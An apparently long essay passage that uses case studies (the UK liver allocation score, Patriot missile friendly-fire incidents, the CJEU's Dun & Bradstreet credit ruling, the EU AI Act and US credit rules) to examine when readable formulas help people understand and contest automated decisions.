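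She then found Harrison's web calculator and saw how strongly age affected the result. Unlike Glenn Rodríguez with his COMPAS score, she could change an input and see how the result changed. She didn't need to read the equations to do this, and reading them might not have helped much. Narayanan and colleagues call the score "too complex to be mentally understood by doctors or patients", although they also describe its parts as interpretable regression models. Both descriptions are fair, because a statistician can explain each coefficient, but nobody at a bedside could combine 22 inputs into two survival curves and subtract the areas under them.

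Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. It gave these figures in reply to Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who had told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The figures show that this claim was overstated, but they don't establish whether the score gives young people a fair share.

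### The case for the score

There are not enough donor livers, so any allocation rule will leave some people waiting too long. The BBC reported that about 700 people were on the waiting list and that 69 had died in the previous year before getting a liver. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told the BBC that the priority must be to prevent such deaths. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another.

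This defence has some merit. In the invented example, the 65-year-old will probably die within a year or so without this liver, while the 25-year-old may live long enough to receive a later one. Her lifetime gain of 34 years assumes she would otherwise never have a transplant, so it overstates what she loses if she is passed over today. A score based on whole lifetimes would also require predicting survival decades ahead, and even shorter-term survival after a transplant is hard to predict.

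Waiting can still do serious harm. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients deteriorate on the list, making a successful transplant less likely, and that some die. Others survive but lose years of work and family life, which the score does not count. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a patient who waited more than three years and became too ill to work.

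Need is a defensible basis for allocation, but NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* also lists the aim of increasing the years of life gained from transplanted livers. A measure that stops at five years is a poor guide to those gains.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025. In April, the seven patient groups asked it to reconsider the weight given to age and to put more emphasis on years gained beyond the cap, since longer-term data were now available. They also wanted independent experts to examine the calculation and quality of life to count. They said the weights were still unclear to patients and asked whether the 2022 change had helped people with cancer.

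PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, responded to the September 2025 draft in *NLOS*. According to that response, the review committee recommended a simpler score based on need, with other clinical factors and possibly quality of life added to UKELD. The committee also recommended that age no longer be "an unadjusted variable", that patients be able to appeal against their priority, and that there be a tool for calculating scores.

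A score based on need would make the five-year limit on benefit largely irrelevant. If it also ignored age, a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same blood results would have the same priority. The younger patient would still get no credit for the extra decades she might live. But if older patients do die sooner at the same UKELD, more of them might die on the list. Removing the race coefficient from the kidney equation involved a similar trade-off between groups.

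Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* at the end of the year that the committee had completed its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe is apparently the researcher who helped expose the cancer error. The policy in force from October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score, with age among its inputs. PSC Support had urged faster action, complaining that some changes to the scheme had still not been made more than five years after officials agreed to them.

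## Patriot missile batteries: explicit rules under time pressure

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to work out that something was wrong, whereas patients and researchers had years to do so with the liver score. They fired, and both of the Tornado's crew died.

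Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classified radar objects using criteria that engineers had written, not a neural network. The accident therefore shows where explicit rules help the people who design, test and operate a weapon, and where they don't.

### How a Tornado met the criteria

The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, explains that Patriot recognised such missiles partly by their flight profile. Another criterion was the lack of a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles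 from around the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait.

The summary does not list the criteria in full, but an invented rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the computer labels an object as an anti-radiation missile if all of these are true:

1. It is heading towards the battery.
2. It is losing height.
3. It is flying faster than 200 metres per second.
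4. It does not answer the IFF signal.

A jet descending towards a nearby base at 250 metres per second, with a broken IFF set, meets all four conditions. Raising the minimum speed to 500 metres per second would spare the jet, but the battery would then miss slower missiles. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked the IFF before the flight and found it working. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture.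 Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no answer. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right.

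### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the American defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriot also destroyed two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of these 11 engagements was a mistake.

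In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. Suppose a rule flags all nine missiles but also wrongly flags one friendly flight in 1,000. It will produce 41 false alarms, 82% of the total. A crew that trusts every alarm will do great harm, even though the rule classifies 99.9% of friendly flights correctly. The same would be true of a neural network with the same error rates.

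The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

### The F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had studied Patriot for more than 35 years, later led the Army's work on the human side of these accidents.

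Under the new arrangement, a battery would fire when three things were true:

automatic mode is on AND the track is classified as a ballistic missile AND a launcher is ready

Then a ballistic missile appeared on the system. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. That order met the last of the three conditions, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

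Radar interference had created a false track of a ballistic missile. As the interceptor approached the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, detected a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

This rule is even simpler than the three-line list for predicting arrests, and anyone who knew the state of the system could have predicted the order's effect. But a readable rule is little help to someone who has lost track of one of its inputs. Reading the classification criteria would not have exposed the false track either, because the error was in the radar data. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews in both accidents had done what they were trained to do.

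### Designer, tester and operator

Designers benefit most from explicit rules. The RAF's board could say which part of the classification was too broad. An engineer can tighten one condition in a written rule and know that the others still work as before. With a network, the engineer would probably have to retrain it and then check whether its behaviour had changed elsewhere.

However, a designer can understand every line of a rule and still use it in the wrong setting. Hawley reports that a contractor's engineer told him the company had adapted Patriot's automatic firing logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, it made sense to accept a high risk of mistakes and let the computer control the firing. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to identify. Hawley calls its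 algorithms "brittle" in that setting, meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A reader could not have learned from the logic alone that it was wrong for the new setting, just as one cannot tell from Kepler's formula that it fails around a heavier star.

A tester can use an explicit rule to choose which cases to test. Reading the four invented conditions is enough to identify the dangerous case, a friendly jet coming in to land with an IFF set that isn't working. Someone testing a network might find the same failure by simulating thousands of friendly flights, but only if the simulations happened to include that combination.

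People had found Patriot's weaknesses long before 2003. Studies that Hawley worked on before the system entered service in 1984 suggested automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. The Army changed its mind after using automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 losses later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The Defense Science Board says training exercises had also shown how badly the encrypted IFF performed, and that the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

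These people had detected the errors, but the Army did not correct them. The same gap between detecting an error and correcting it kept the race coefficient in the kidney equation for 20 years. Hawley partly blames how the American military buys weapons. Formal testing comes when development is nearly complete, and by then there is rarely time or money for a redesign. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes certifying autonomous weapons before the government awards a contract. It argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems that operators can do little about once a weapon is in service.

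An explicit formula gives the operator little help in the last minute. If the display had listed the criteria beside the Tornado's track, the crew would have seen that it met all of them. That might have made them more confident, as the visible formula seems to have done for people pricing the three-bathroom apartment. The crew needed facts that the rule left out, such as which friendly aircraft were flying home.

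The same rule could help an operator who studies it beforehand. Hawley argues that operators must understand how the control algorithms determine what the system does, or they will not know when to step in. A crew that had learned that a descending friendly jet without IFF looks like an anti-radiation missile might have held fire for a few more seconds. After 2003, the Army added such incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

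This is a reason to be cautious about the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley says that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. In his view, a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He would still keep automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who intervene too much. With so little time to decide, tighter criteria and a working IFF would probably have protected the Tornado better than a more readable display.

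### DARPA's user studies

DARPA, whose chart Rudin criticised, studied how explanations affect users in its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. In a retrospective, the programme's managers reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most helpful when the system was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

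The last finding is more encouraging than the apartment experiments. The Tornado was this kind of unusual case, but the Patriot crew would have had to absorb an explanation within a minute while believing a missile was coming at them. Much of the programme's research also concerned explanations of neural networks, so its results are weak evidence on whether an equation would have served users better.

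### The case for equations in weapons

Supporters of equation-form models have a good argument when a weapon's task follows known physics. Suppose a missile 30 kilometres away approaches at 600 metres per second, and an interceptor flies straight at it at 1,400 metres per second. The gap closes at 2,000 metres per second, so they meet after 15 seconds. An engineer can derive this formula, check its units and rely on it at untested speeds, provided both speeds stay constant. The guidance system in *ARYA* relies on calculations of this kind.

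A classification rule has to rely on signs such as speed, height and IFF replies, which can overlap or fail, because no law of physics distinguishes a friendly aircraft from a hostile one. Both of Patriot's fatal errors began with a wrong classification. Even a perfect intercept equation can't correct that kind of error, because it only calculates how to reach the chosen target.

Networks could have an advantage in classification if they can combine many weak signs from the raw radar signal. A formula made of individual radar readings would mean little to a human reader, as would one made of pixels in a medical image. But a network might have confused the Tornado with a missile too, especially if its training data contained few friendly aircraft with faulty IFF.

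Perreault and colleagues name the military among the fields where a prediction is useful only with an explanation, but they take the applied examples for their readable rules from medicine and industry. The Patriot investigations cannot supply the missing military example because they examined a system with engineered rules and had no network to compare it with. A useful experiment would give trained crews the same simulated tracks, with classifications from either a short formula or an equally accurate network. It would include some friendly aircraft that both models misclassify and count how many of these the crews shoot down.

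### What military policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that a weapon's technology and data be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". How transparent, auditable and explainable they must be depends on the potential consequences if the weapon attacks something by mistake or an unauthorised person interferes with it.

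Paul Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, notes that this wording was new in 2023. He connects the change with the rise of deep neural networks, which are often hard to explain and had only begun to spread when the Pentagon issued the original directive in 2012.

The directive does not require equations or forbid networks. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Presumably, a network could comply if its developers documented it well and could explain its behaviour to the right people, while a short formula would not comply if a contractor kept it secret from them.

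The directive sets separate requirements for the controls and displays that operators use. Trained operators must be able to understand them readily, see the status of the system, and tell which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. These requirements address the confusion that led to the loss of the F-18 more directly than a readable classification rule would. Patriot's engineered criteria might well have met the transparency requirement in 2003, but they would still have matched the Tornado.

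The directive also exempts some weapons from an extra review by senior officials. These include supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, so a Patriot battery guarding a base seems to qualify. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for transparency and testing.

British and NATO policies take a similar approach and express no preference for equations over networks. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, a 2024 directive requires British forces to maintain "appropriate human oversight" of AI. Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence also requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of these systems. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility, explainability and traceability.

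The American wording may change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never before had a fixed revision schedule. The memorandum's stated reasons are the rapid progress of AI and respect for the chain of command, and its instruction to update the directive does not mention the form of a model.

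Congress has also taken up the subject. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported on one set of proposals in July 2026. A separate Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would write design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons into law, so a defence secretary could not change them by reissuing a directive.

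## A refused phone contract: when a formula is not an explanation

The Pentagon's directive requires weapons that the relevant personnel can understand. European data protection law also gives a person affected by an automated decision the right to an explanation. The EU's highest court had to decide what that explanation must contain after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract.

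### CK's credit score

The court calls the woman CK. The phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about how it had used her data. D&B went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

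The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) sets out the facts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). D&B had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Even if true, this would explain little, because if five facts about a person each count for up to 20 points, any of them could have led to the refusal. The score also indicated very good credit, whereas the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. D&B had apparently described a different calculation from the one that counted against her.

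An Austrian federal court ruled against D&B in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already complied, although it had told CK nothing more. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also said D&B should provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had used the formula it disclosed.

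The list suggests that D&B's model was something like a points score, with a fixed value for each range of age or income. If so, a statistician could have read it easily, and it was a black box, like COMPAS, only because it was secret.

### What the court required

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much CK was entitled to know. When a company makes a decision solely by automated means and it seriously affects someone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that this is a genuine right to an explanation. D&B must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, however complex the calculation.

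The court held that neither "a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This weakens the claim that an equation explains itself. Even with the complete and exact formula that the expert asked for, CK might not have known why she was refused.

The court reasoned from the purpose of the explanation, which is to let a person give her view of the decision and contest it. Whether an explanation succeeds therefore depends partly on who reads it. Because the court mentioned only complex formulas, a company could argue that a three-line points score is understandable without further explanation. That may be true for applicants comfortable with arithmetic, but others would need someone to apply the formula to their case.

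The CJEU said the Vienna court could instead accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The CJEU gave this as an example of a sufficient explanation but did not require it.

The GDPR gives people a separate right to see their data and have errors corrected. Glenn Rodríguez found the wrong entry in his COMPAS questionnaire but could not show its effect, so he would have needed both this right and the right to an explanation.

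### Who sees a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The company's interest in secrecy cannot justify withholding everything from her. The same procedure protects other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

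This procedure could give the formula to an expert, who could enter CK's data, compare the result with the score D&B reported, and check whether the explanation describes the real calculation. CK could not check this from a plain-language explanation, however clear.

### Sixty points short

A linear formula makes it easy to calculate how different data would have changed a decision. Suppose a phone company accepts applicants with at least 500 points and uses this invented score:

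score = 400 + 10 × years at current address + 0.05 × monthly income in euros − 40 × late payments in the past two years

An applicant has lived at her address for three years, earns €1,800 a month and has made two late payments. Her score is 400 + 30 + 90 − 80 = 440, so she is 60 points short. Dividing the shortfall by a coefficient gives the change in that input that would have been enough by itself:

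| Input | Calculation | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 60 / 10 | 6 more years |
| Monthly income | 60 / 0.05 | €1,200 more |
| Late payments | 60 / 40 = 1.5 | 2 fewer |

Late payments come in whole numbers, so she would have needed to avoid both. She could also have combined changes. One fewer late payment and €400 more income would have added 40 + 20 = 60 points.

The company can now tell her that it would have accepted her if she had had no late payments, or if her income had been €3,000. The formula helped produce this explanation but isn't part of it, so she can understand the explanation without seeing a coefficient.

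A logistic formula works the same way once the company converts its cut-off from a probability to log-odds. But not every formula is easy to solve. In the heart-disease formula with nested sines, several different cholesterol levels can give the same output, and a small rise can change the diagnosis and a further rise change it back. Finding the smallest change that would alter the diagnosis would take a search, as it does with a network.

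These answers also reveal part of the formula. The applicant can see that six years at an address count as much as €1,200 of monthly income, so one year counts as much as €200. With enough such answers, a competitor could work out the ratios between all the coefficients. A company with a linear score therefore has reason to worry about its trade secret, and a court may have to decide how many changes the company must disclose.

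An honest answer can still mislead by omission. Suppose the formula started from 460 points instead of 400 but took 60 points off for being a woman, so that the applicant's score was still 440. The company could truthfully tell her that €1,200 more income would have been enough, without revealing that being a man would have been enough too. An expert who had the formula would notice the coefficient. The applicant's explanation should therefore cover characteristics she cannot change, since these may be her best grounds for a complaint.

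### Getting the same answer from a network

With a neural network, the company has to change the applicant's data and run the model again. To find the income at which she would have succeeded, it could try every €50 step from €1,800 to €5,000, which takes 64 runs. If the developers have built the network so that a higher income never lowers the score, the company can start in the middle of the range and keep halving it, which takes about six runs. Without that guarantee, she might pass at €2,600, fail at €2,800 and pass again at €3,100, so the company would have to try every step to be sure of finding the smallest rise that would get her accepted.

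Combinations of changes are too numerous to try one by one. Instead, a program can start from the applicant's real data x and look for altered data x′ that make this quantity as small as possible:

(f(x′) − cut-off)² + λ × distance(x, x′)

Here f is the network's score. The first term is small when the altered data bring the score close to the cut-off, and the second is small when the altered data stay close to the applicant's real data. The number λ sets how much closeness counts. The program changes the data in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the total fastest. It may stop at a change that works but is not the smallest. This is unsurprising, since Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is hard for networks in general.

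The program may also propose an impossible applicant, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years at the same employer, unless the company rules out such combinations. The algebra for a linear score has the same weakness, because it lets each input change independently.

Once the company has found a change that would reverse the refusal, the explanation is as exact for a network as for a linear score. But an outsider could spot a false explanation more easily with the linear score. Under that score, a late payment takes 40 points off every applicant's total, so a consumer group could compare explanations given to different people and notice one that does not fit. In a network, the effect of a late payment can vary between applicants.

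### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to National Law Review.

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. In a case like CK's, the phone company would receive these instructions and the applicant would not.

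The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The apartment experiments suggest that this bias matters for equations too, because people who saw the formula stayed closer to its mistaken price.

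*Article 86* gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on a system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. But it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so CK would still have relied on the GDPR. Article 86 could help an applicant if a clerk weighed the score against other facts before refusing her.

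None of these articles requires an inherently interpretable model. Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include post-hoc explanations of a network. A well-documented network could therefore comply, and a short formula might not if it came without adequate instructions. The Act lets developers decide how to make the output interpretable, so someone who wants equations for high-stakes decisions cannot cite the Act as requiring them.

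#### Dates of application

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as reasons that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible. As of December 2026, the dates for systems on the Annex III list are:

| Provision | Who receives the information | Date of application |
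|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | Person affected | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it would not normally help a patient understand a risk score built into a device.

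artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation, and the EU did not postpone it. However, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the classification rules for Annex III systems mostly apply only from December 2027. A company that refuses someone credit before then could argue that none of its systems yet counts as high-risk. For now, an applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

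If a developer lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

#### How far the ruling reaches

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the CJEU's reading of the GDPR should also apply to Article 86. Both laws use the word "meaningful", and both explanations are supposed to help people enforce their rights. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. This would have helped CK, who had to go through an authority and several courts.

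According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right and the new one covers only high-risk systems. That seems right for fully automated credit decisions. The new right may matter more where officials or employers use a score but make the final decision themselves.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

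The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. A linear score makes these reasons easy to find. Suppose the typical successful applicant in the invented example has lived at the same address for eight years, earns €2,200 a month and has no late payments. The refused applicant gets 80 fewer points than this for late payments, 50 fewer for time at her address and 20 fewer for income. The company could give the first two as its main reasons. Unlike an explanation by changed data, these reasons don't tell her what would have been enough for her to be accepted. Their order could also change if the company compared her with a different typical applicant.

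According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, ruled that lenders remain responsible for these notices when they use AI, even if another company supplies the model. The CFPB withdrew some guidance documents in 2025, so this ruling may no longer stand, but the Act itself requires the notices.

According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a new credit rule from the regulator took effect on 21 July 2026. It removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes. None of these changes concerns the duty to give reasons.

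Without the effects test, an applicant can do less with those reasons. The test covered lending criteria that look neutral but exclude some groups more often than others. Points for years at the same address, for example, could disadvantage recent immigrants. An applicant may still learn from her notice that a short stay at her address counted against her, but she can no longer challenge that criterion under the effects test in the CFPB's rules.
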